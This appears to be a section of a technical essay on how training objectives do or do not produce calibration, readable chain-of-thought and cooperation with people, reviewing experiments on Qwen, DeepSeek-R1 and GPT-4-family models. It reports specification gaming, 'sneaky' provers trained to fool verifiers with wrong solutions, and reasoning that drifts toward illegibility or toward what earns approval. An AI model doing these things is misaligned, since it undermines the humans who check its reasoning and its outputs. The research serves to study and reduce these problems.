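For calibration to follow, the corrections must also fail to lower the loss on new cases. This may explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Engineers trained those networks until they fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so no correction could lower the loss on the training data, but one could still lower it on new images. Current models have the same objective but train on enough data that the two losses nearly coincide, which allows calibration to follow.

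### Calibration within groups, but unequal errors

A predictor can be calibrated overall but not within each group. If it outputs 0.6 for two equally large groups and the event happens to 50% of one and 70% of the other, the errors cancel. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that minimising prediction error limits this problem too. For squared loss,

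average calibration gap within groups ≤ 4√(L(f) − L\*)

Here L(f) is the predictor's average loss, and L\* is the loss of the best predictor that uses both the available features and each person's group. If L(f) − L\* is 0.0001, the average gap is at most 0.04. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the same difference allows a gap of up to 0.2.

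This theorem requires predictions close to the best possible, which is a much stronger condition than requiring that no simple correction would improve them. But the model doesn't need group membership as an input, as long as the other features provide most of the information that group membership would add to the prediction.

Another of their results concerns separation, a different idea of fairness, which requires people with the same outcome to receive the same average score whatever their group. Suppose that 30% of one group and 50% of an equally large group reoffend, and that a predictor's only input is each person's group. Its best predictions are 0.3 for everyone in the first group and 0.5 for everyone in the second. These scores are calibrated within each group, but they violate separation because people who would not reoffend get 0.3 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. If a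 court detains everyone who scores above 0.4, it wrongly detains all the people in the second group who would not reoffend, and nobody in the first.

Liu and colleagues show that the best predictor's separation gap is at least C·Q, where Q is the average distance between each group's rate and the overall rate (0.1 here) and C is the share of the variation in outcomes that remains unpredictable (about 0.96 here). The gap is therefore at least about 0.096. This minimum is zero only if the groups have equal rates or the outcomes are perfectly predictable. Better training brings a model closer to the best predictor, and so brings its separation gap closer to the best predictor's gap.

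They tested both results with logistic regression on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were approximately calibrated by gender and by race, and only slightly less so when the model didn't receive those attributes. As the number of training examples grew, a measure closely related to the calibration gap shrank, but the separation gap didn't. Logistic regression evidently suited these data better than the overlapping ranges in the counterexample.

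In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that a widely used score for predicting reoffending had different false positive rates for black and white defendants. The organisation that produced the score replied that this difference followed from the score's calibration by race. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that calibration is weak evidence of any special effort to be fair, because ordinary training tends to produce it.

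### Language models before RL

Language models first learn to reduce a prediction error called log loss, so the same argument should apply to them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version. It multiplies the probabilities of all responses above some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they total 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has the same size as the difference between how often those responses occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text. If there is any difference, some other value of s lowers the loss. The absence of a difference is a weak form of calibration because it involves only one threshold. But measurements that OpenAI published in 2023 show the stronger form too. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after learning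 to predict text, and less so after RL.

Open-ended answers are harder to analyse, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Models trained only to predict text were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models with further training and models that wrote out their reasoning first were not.

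Nakkiran and colleagues extend Błasiok and colleagues' argument. To correct its confidence in "Paris", a model must adjust the probabilities of its first words, so it must be able to estimate how likely it is to answer "Paris" before it starts writing. That is harder when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would improve it. They only partly prove that models can make these corrections easily and that training finds them.

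Log loss leads to confident false statements as well as calibration. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated text predictor must make some factual errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering only the questions it can answer reliably and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would then no longer match the frequencies in its training text.

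### A right-or-wrong reward

RLVR usually replaces log loss with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect on calibration depends on how one measures the model's confidence.

If the model writes its confidence next to its answer, it receives the same reward whether it writes 60% or 99%. Any calibration in the written number must then be inherited or due to chance.

The reward does affect the probability with which the model chooses each answer. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A model that chooses A with probability v gets an average reward of 0.6v + 0.4(1 − v), which is 0.52 when v = 0.6 and 0.60 when v = 1. Like absolute error, this reward is optimised by putting all the probability on the more likely answer.

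Giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" also discourages the model from admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is therefore never the best response. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined graded answers this way.

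Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained each of three sizes of the Qwen3 language model on the same 500 examples per task, using either log loss on the correct answer or reinforcement learning (RL) with a right-or-wrong reward. They measured expected calibration error by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. On common-sense questions, the smallest model's error was 0.30 before training, 0.07 after training with log loss and 0.24 after RL. Its accuracy was 67%, 69% and 74%, respectively.

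The models were already overconfident before RL, assigning probabilities close to 1 to most of their answers, and RL left them that way. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the fall in error to better accuracy. The comparison is also imperfect because the models trained with RL wrote out their reasoning and the others didn't. By the time a model has written its reasoning, the answer is usually fixed, so the probability of the final word carries little information about the model's uncertainty.

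Other experiments found that RL made models' confidence less informative. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tracked a model during training with GRPO, a common RL algorithm. The model's accuracy on test questions rose steadily, while its confidence became steadily less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the same algorithm made a Llama model more confident in both its correct and incorrect responses, and narrowed the difference in confidence between them.

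### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for confidence to the reward. If q is the confidence that the model writes and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

Damani and colleagues prove that a model always maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

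The result depends on the exact form of the reward. With only the squared term, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get the maximum score of 0, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would average −0.24. Replacing the squared term with log loss also fails, because the honest attempt would then average 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while the deliberately wrong answer would still score 0.

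They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that low confidence would sometimes be justified. They also tested the model on six other question sets not used in training.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
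|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, calibration error fell on HotpotQA because the model got more answers right. The errors in the table, 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tests, equal the share of answers it got wrong, which is the error a model would have if it claimed certainty about every answer. Adding the confidence term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, although an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

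The first row also shows a limit of the theorems. This model had only learned to predict text, and its stated confidence was very poorly calibrated. Log loss scores the probabilities the model assigns to words, but it doesn't measure whether a percentage the model writes about its own answer is accurate.

Adding this term to the reward makes calibration part of the specified objective. The experiment shows that designers may be able to get a property easily if they can specify it.

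Even a reward that requires calibration doesn't always produce it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a larger Qwen model with a similar reward. Over 437 training steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The paper notes that the researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. Training the same model on examples of suitable confidence statements reduced the calibration error to 0.03, so the model could state its confidence well.

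A likely explanation is that RL can only reinforce responses that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that a model whose stated confidence starts out concentrated on a few values explores too little during RL. Giving it a wider range of values beforehand improved calibration across 16 tests. Another possible explanation comes from Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the adjustments that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. They get better results by separating the two. Such a conflict would be compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best possible strategy, not how training reaches it.

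### Evidence that RL can help

In some comparisons of finished models, the one trained with RL is better calibrated. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company that had gone through RL. On factual questions that both attempted, calibration error was 0.50 for V3 and 0.32 for R1. R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for V3, and its accuracy on the extra questions it answered was modest.

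In two smaller Qwen families, the reasoning models were worse calibrated than the ordinary ones. Even those that learned to reason by imitating examples, without RL, were worse calibrated, so a right-or-wrong reward isn't the only possible cause.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models on trivia questions, which both kinds answer about equally well. Writing out doubts may help a model estimate them. Damani and colleagues found some support for this when they asked the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the confidence term had a far larger effect, giving an error of 0.09 without this analysis.

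### How far the argument extends

The calibration results suggest that, in general, two conditions must hold for an unstated property to follow from an objective. Whenever the property is missing, some change that restores it must improve the score, and training must be able to find that change. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't meet the first condition for stated confidence, because correcting the confidence doesn't increase the reward. For the larger Qwen model, training seems to have been unable to find the change that would improve the score.

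A formula for a property makes it possible to prove when the property follows from an objective, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Separation has an exact formula, and minimising prediction error still works against it. Calibration is an unusually favourable case because a proper loss already scores the probabilities whose long-run accuracy people care about. Calibration and log loss both depend only on the predicted probability and the outcome, so one can write down the correction for miscalibrated probabilities and calculate how much it reduces the loss.

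Nobody can write down the function that turns a clumsy proof into an elegant one, so nobody can prove that every such change would improve a score. But researchers can test particular changes, for example by rewriting part of a model's chain of thought in plainer language, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether it gets more answers right. If plainer reasoning reliably did better, a reward for correct answers would favour it, at least for that model and task, just as log loss favours changing a predicted probability from 0.8 to 0.6. If it made no difference, the reward would give no more incentive for legible reasoning than it gives for calibrated stated confidence.

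## Training experiments: readable reasoning

Although RLVR usually scores only the final answer, it also changes the chain of thought, because the model produces the two together.

All but one of the experiments below use the GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) algorithm. The model answers the same question several times, typically 8 or 16, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are right, each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

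All the tokens in a response share one score, so if a right response contains an essential line of algebra, a pointless repetition and a sentence in Chinese, training reinforces all three. Over many responses, a habit that doesn't affect the answer appears about equally often in right and wrong ones, so the rewards and penalties for it roughly cancel out. A habit that leads to more right answers becomes more common, whether or not it leaves the reasoning readable.

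### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, is a large-scale example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers applied RL directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for enclosing the reasoning between a pair of markers. The markers made the reasoning easy to find, but the reward for using them did not depend on what the reasoning contained.

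Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer chains of thought, try alternative approaches and check its own work, although nobody had demonstrated or rewarded these useful habits. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. But the chains of thought were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

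DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the starting model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. Little in the training discouraged mixing. The objective penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, but the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore did not keep the model close to its original style for long.

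DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward to the RL stage, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If 30 of the 200 words in an otherwise English chain of thought are Chinese, this reward is 0.85 instead of 1.

To test how this reward affects performance, the researchers trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. With the reward, language consistency remained stable, mathematics results were about the same and coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the weaker coding results because people prefer readable output. The full-size R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a little above R1-Zero, but its training differed in several other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

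Without the reward, the smaller model's language consistency gradually deteriorated, even though it had started from the same conversational examples as R1. RL on correct answers can evidently degrade a model's existing readable style. The language-consistency reward prevents one kind of deterioration, but it is a narrow proxy for readability, since a paragraph of meaningless English would earn full reward.

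### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A chain of thought in fluent English can be useless to a reader if it leaves out the steps that matter or played no part in producing the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) develops a measure for each problem.

The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average effect on the model's answer of cutting its chain of thought short. Suppose the chain has T tokens and leads to the answer y. For each k from 1 to T, the researchers keep only the first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it assigns to y. They compare this with p_T, its probability after the whole chain. To do so, they treat the two numbers as the chances of heads for two biased coins and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), a standard measure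 of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The final score is the average over all the cuts:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

If the model gives y a probability of 0.9 throughout, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last few words and then jumps to 0.9, almost every cut contributes about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), so CIR is close to 0.37.

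A low CIR does not always mean that the model ignored its reasoning. Suppose the model makes the same jump after a tenth of the chain and spends the rest checking the answer. CIR is then only about 0.04, because most of the cuts come after the model has settled on y. Long stretches of checking, like those R1-Zero learned to write, could lower CIR in this way.

The sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a chain of thought is clear enough to lead another reader to an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the model's answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which tries to reach an answer from it, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A chain consisting only of "apply each operation in order" fails, because a reader who hasn't seen the question can't tell what the operations are.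 Yu and colleagues call the test permissive, since a chain can pass it with some steps missing.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from the ReasoningGym collection. The tasks include geometry, small sudoku puzzles, sorting words and rotating grids of numbers. They mostly chose tasks that the model could already do some of the time.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Tasks with high initial scores tended to have high final scores, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. The kind of reasoning the model wrote before training therefore influenced what it wrote afterwards.

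In an advanced geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations of lines and the point where they met. In a task that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a loose restatement of the instructions. The most extreme case came from another model, Llama 3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called futoshiki. The prompt marked the place for reasoning with the placeholder "reasoning process here", and by the end of training the model's entire chain of thought was that phrase.

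To test whether such chains contributed anything, the researchers trained new copies of Qwen2.5-3B to answer without any reasoning. On the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the models that reasoned, averaging about 5 percentage points better. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. The proofs left open whether the score would fall if the property disappeared, and these results are direct evidence that on many of these tasks it would not. On those tasks, the reward therefore provided no incentive to keep the chain of thought informative.

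CIR and SR both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, SR fell 63% of the time. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model can learn many of the tasks without a chain of thought, but that harder ones seem to require better intermediate steps. They found some support for this in the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy there rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

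The paper's own example from MATH shows that a high SR does not guarantee good reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. The trained model's chain of thought is longer and more detailed than the original one, but it describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. That triangle also has an area of 4.5, so a reader who followed the chain would get the right answer but misidentify the shape.

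### Demonstrations and added rewards

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write out solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then applied the usual RL. The table gives approximate final scores.

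| Demonstrations before RL | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both measures kept rising during RL, although it still rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without demonstrations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger demonstration sets. The demonstrations may also have taught the model better ways to solve the problems, so this does not prove that clearer reasoning caused the improvement. But it suggests that RL had previously failed to find a clearer and more successful way of working, much as it seemed to do with calibrated confidence in the larger Qwen model.

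The other remedy was to reward the missing property directly. In separate runs, the researchers added SR or CIR to the reward for a correct answer. To save computing time, they calculated CIR from ten cuts instead of one at every token. Each added reward generally raised both measures, and final accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward. In three further runs with the CIR reward, accuracy again ended close to the baseline, although the baseline had improved faster early in training. The researchers did not repeat the SR runs in the same way because calling GPT-4o-mini cost too much.

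A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its chain of thought, because the reader would then have the question both times. The researchers therefore also evaluated the chains with a stricter version of SR that removes any paraphrase of the question, and this version rose too. Another language model judged that the chains contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations than before. However, their vocabulary was less rich than after training on the demonstrations alone.

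Training for consistent language made DeepSeek's model slightly worse at coding, whereas these rewards do not seem to have reduced final accuracy, probably because the reasoning they replaced was contributing little. This would correspond to having unused budget in the budget example.

### Training with a weaker reader

In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested legibility on human readers, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

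The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was right. The contractors were reliable on solutions from the starting model, but noticeably slower and less accurate on those from the trained one. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve consistently, where a human check would be most useful.

Kirchner and colleagues then added a reader to the training. Their method alternates between training a small model, the verifier, and a much larger one, the prover. The verifier first learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover then trains by RL in two roles, earning reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that it scores highly. In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, which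 makes it harder to fool.

After several rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The prover also solved many more problems than at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax. To avoid it, they suggest letting the model reason freely and then write a separate proof for the reader.

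The verifier's size made a large difference. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions stayed hard for people to follow. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check anything, while the sneaky prover may find it easier to predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poor training settings caused these failures.

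In a more recent method, the weaker model helps write the solutions instead of judging them. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) starts with two identical copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. Training updates one copy, the senior, and leaves the other, the junior, unchanged. The two write each solution together, and the writer of each word is chosen at random with equal odds. The pair receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then adjusts the senior, using only the tokens that the senior wrote.

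The reward depends on reasoning that a weaker model can continue, although nothing in it defines or measures legibility. If the senior starts a calculation in a private shorthand, the junior may have to continue it a word later. If the junior then makes a mistake, the pair gets no reward, and training makes the senior's contribution less likely. This is the case in the budget example where performance cannot rise far above legibility.

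The handoffs are timed to prevent a form of specification gaming. If the models changed places only at the end of a sentence, the senior model could keep control by never finishing one. The researchers therefore toss for control at word boundaries, since it is much harder to write fluently without starting new words. Long formulas contain few word boundaries, so the researchers also force a toss after 32 tokens without a boundary.

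They tested the trained models on four sets of competition problems, first alone and then taking turns with the junior, switching writers at each paragraph break. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right. The last column is the score with the junior as a percentage of the solo score.

| Training of the senior | Alone | With the junior | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
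| GRPO with a strong penalty for differing from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The solo scores of the ordinary and tandem seniors differed by less than the margin of error. When each worked with the junior, the tandem senior scored 2.3 percentage points higher. This lead is modest, but a paired test on three of the four sets suggests it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers also chose the writer of each paragraph at random, the tandem senior still led on all four sets, but by less.

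The second row shows the results when Jiao and colleagues explicitly penalised the senior for differing from the junior. A weak penalty made almost no difference, while a strong one lowered the solo score by more than five points. The penalty applies wherever the senior's next word would differ from the junior's, even where the senior has found something better. Tandem training lets the senior differ as long as the pair still reaches the right answer.

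The researchers also measured how well the junior could predict the senior's solo chains of thought, one token at a time. Its average surprise was 8.6% lower for the tandem senior than for the ordinary one. Most of the improvement came in steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L = 3 works". Steps that make sense on their own were about equally predictable for both seniors. The ordinary senior had come to overuse headings, bold labels and horizontal lines. The tandem senior used more phrases that connect steps, such as "This gives".

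Jiao and colleagues caution that success under handoffs does not prove that the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The pair might instead succeed because the two models divide the work, one corrects the other's mistakes, or the junior partly works out the answer itself. Predictability is also only indirect evidence of understanding, since a reader can predict a familiar phrase without following the argument. The junior is a copy of the senior from before training, so the results mainly concern whether a model remains compatible with its earlier version. They did not test human readers, but they suggest future work could pair the senior with models of particular levels of human skill.

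### Whether to make legibility a goal

Tandem training produces legibility without directly rewarding it, while DeepSeek, Kirchner and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all include some measure of legibility in the reward. A general argument for the indirect approach comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who claimed in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some states are essentially by-products, which people can reach only while aiming at something else. For example, trying hard to fall asleep tends to keep people awake, and trying to be spontaneous doesn't work.

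DeepSeek got consistent language by rewarding it, so readable wording does not seem to be a property that training can produce only indirectly. A better candidate is the value of a chain of thought as evidence of how the model reached its answer, because that value depends partly on the model not having written it to please a reader. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make it less informative, because the model may learn to write what earns approval instead of the reasoning it used.

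Some of the experiments contain milder versions of this problem. Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers only to convince the verifier, whether or not their solutions were correct. When trained against small verifiers from the early rounds, these provers learned to write convincing solutions that were mostly wrong. Larger verifiers and those from later rounds were much harder to fool. DeepSeek found that scores from a learned judge of helpfulness could rise while the model's performance on programming problems fell. It used that judge only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training stage, and applied it only to the summary that follows the chain of thought, to interfere less with the reasoning.

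The best opposing evidence here comes from the rewards that Yu and colleagues added. They made the chain of thought more informative by both of the paper's measures, with no apparent loss of accuracy. The result for CIR is particularly relevant because CIR measures what happens to the answer when part of the reasoning is missing, which more polished prose would not change.

A model could still raise CIR by waiting to commit to an answer it could have given at once. The reasoning would then be causally important only because the reward had made it so. SR is closer to a reward for appearance because it depends on a reader, so the stricter version was a necessary check.

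Neither measure requires the reasoning to be correct. One chain of thought from the runs with added rewards miscounts the 1s in the binary form of 102,202,527. It writes out a binary number with eight 1s, then gives the count as sixteen, when the true count is 17. This is more legible than the vague text it replaced, because it looks more like a calculation and a reader can find the mistake, but readers could easily mistake that legibility for reliability.

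Elster's argument is therefore a reason to be careful about which property the reward measures, but not a reason to never reward legibility. The case for leaving legibility out of the reward is strongest when the only available measure is a reader's impression, and weaker when researchers can test the property by intervening, as they do when they cut a chain of thought short. If the model wrote a separate proof for the reader, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest, the reasoning itself would not be under pressure to be legible. The proof would help people check the answer but would reveal less about how the model found it.

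### From small models to large ones

Small models take so little compute to train that researchers can repeat the training many times and change one thing at a time. The 40 tasks are enough to show that a reward for correct answers does not guarantee informative reasoning.

These experiments don't establish how often the problem occurs in larger models. Yu and colleagues' results vary with model size. With 1.5 billion parameters, both measures ended low on most tasks. With 7 billion, SR generally rose, although CIR stayed close to zero on some tasks. Further growth could make the problem more or less common. A larger model can work out more before it writes anything, so it may need a chain of thought on fewer of these tasks. But people also give larger models harder problems, where written working may be essential.

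The smaller experiments also allowed much shorter reasoning than DeepSeek did. Yu and colleagues limited each chain of thought to 1,024 tokens, and Jiao and colleagues limited each response to 3,000 during training. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768, and later 65,536. R1-Zero began to use "wait" heavily only after about 8,000 steps, close to when DeepSeek doubled the limit. Habits that develop only in very long chains of thought, whether helpful or not, would not appear in the smaller experiments.

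Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in much stronger systems. Jiao and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 test while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. They also cite analyses that attribute part of the gain from RLVR to the places where a trained model's choice of words differs most from the original model's. If that is right, some illegibility helps make these models better, and removing it could reduce performance more in a strong model than in a small one.

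Only Kirchner and colleagues tested human readers. These were contractors who could probably have solved the grade-school problems themselves. None of these experiments tested whether people can follow a model's reasoning on problems they could not have solved.

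## Training experiments: working with people

A driver who meets another car on a narrow road has to act at once, and the right action depends on what the other car does. Researchers often train systems for such situations by self-play, in which every partner is a copy of the system with the same habits. People have their own habits, which a reward for reaching a destination doesn't specify.

### Which side of the road

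Suppose two cars approach each other on an unmarked road, and each keeps either to its own right or to its own left. If both make the same choice they pass safely, and each gets a reward of 1. If they choose differently they crash, and each gets −1. One network drives both cars and keeps right with probability p. The average reward is

p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The average reward is 0 when p, the probability of keeping right, is 0.5, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0 or 1. Training therefore moves p away from 0.5, in a direction that depends on which side happened to be more common early on. At p = 0.52, the average reward is 0.04 for keeping right and -0.04 for keeping left. Training makes keeping right more common, which increases its advantage. At p = 0.48, the same process ends with every car on the left.

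Both finished networks have a perfect score in self-play. On a road where people keep right, one would score 1 and the other −1.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out another difference between copies and people. Cars that meet only copies of themselves may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. A smaller gap earns more reward if it saves time, so the options here aren't tied.

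The objective doesn't determine which side of the road to drive on, so that information has to come from somewhere else. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), it came from a map. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained a network to imitate drivers in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested it on simulated roads in Boston. In one scene a car kept left and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. The researchers then continued training by self-play on a map of Boston that included the direction of traffic, and in the same scene the cars kept right. Their reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road, but the simulator used the map to place the cars and their goals, so keeping left no longer scored as well as keeping right.

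However, the difference in which side of the road traffic drives on explained little of the overall failure. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Boston map so that traffic kept left, the Singapore network's success rate rose only from 36.7% to 38.2%. The two cities also differ in the shape of their roads and junctions, and in how traffic behaves.

### Why chess is different

In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, an unfamiliar opponent is much less of a problem. These games have equilibrium strategies, which guarantee a player at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random, with each option equally likely, gives an average score of zero against any opponent. An opponent who departs from the equilibrium can't lower that result, because anything that hurts one player helps the other.

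"Everyone keeps left" is also an equilibrium, since no driver gains by switching sides alone, but if a partner does switch, both cars crash. Real training may not reach an equilibrium in either kind of game, but in the zero-sum game the reward at least favours play that is robust against unfamiliar opponents.

The guarantee holds only for two players, as experiments with the board game Diplomacy show. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and nobody gets far without help from some of the others. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained agents without human data for a version of the game in which players can't talk. Their method produced superhuman play in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game it produced a strategy that was incompatible with agents trained on human games.

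### Overcooked

A simplified version of the video game Overcooked became a standard test of cooperation with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both cooks the same reward. One kitchen is a narrow ring, where cooks going in opposite directions block each other.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some agents by self-play and others with a model of human play, fitted to recordings of people playing a cooking game together. The self-play agents scored very well with each other but much worse with a second human model that the researchers had kept aside for testing. The agents trained with a human model did better with this second model, and the results with real players were mostly similar. Both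 groups had the same reward for soup, so the difference came from their training partners.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used no recordings of human play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains many separate agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saves a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of its training. A new agent then trains with all these saved partners, which no longer learn. In tests with people, this agent scored higher than ordinary self-play agents and an agent trained with a model of human play. Participants also preferred it. Leaving out the early, less skilled partners made the final agent worse at playing with unfamiliar partners.

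The road game shows why this can work. Suppose half the saved partners keep right and half keep left. A network with a fixed habit now averages 0, while one that sees which side the other car has taken and matches it earns 1. The reward is unchanged, but a high score now requires adapting to a stranger, much as tandem training made a model's score depend on a weaker partner. This prepares an agent only for habits similar to those of some saved partner, so a human custom that no random start leads to would still be unfamiliar.

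### Anchoring to human play

In later work on Diplomacy, researchers fitted a model to human games, then trained an agent by self-play while penalising it for departing from that model. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, agents trained this way cooperated better with human partners.

The driving experiments use the same idea. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the human model's choices, τ, and the trained network's choices, π:

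λ · Σ τ(a) · ln(τ(a)/π(a))

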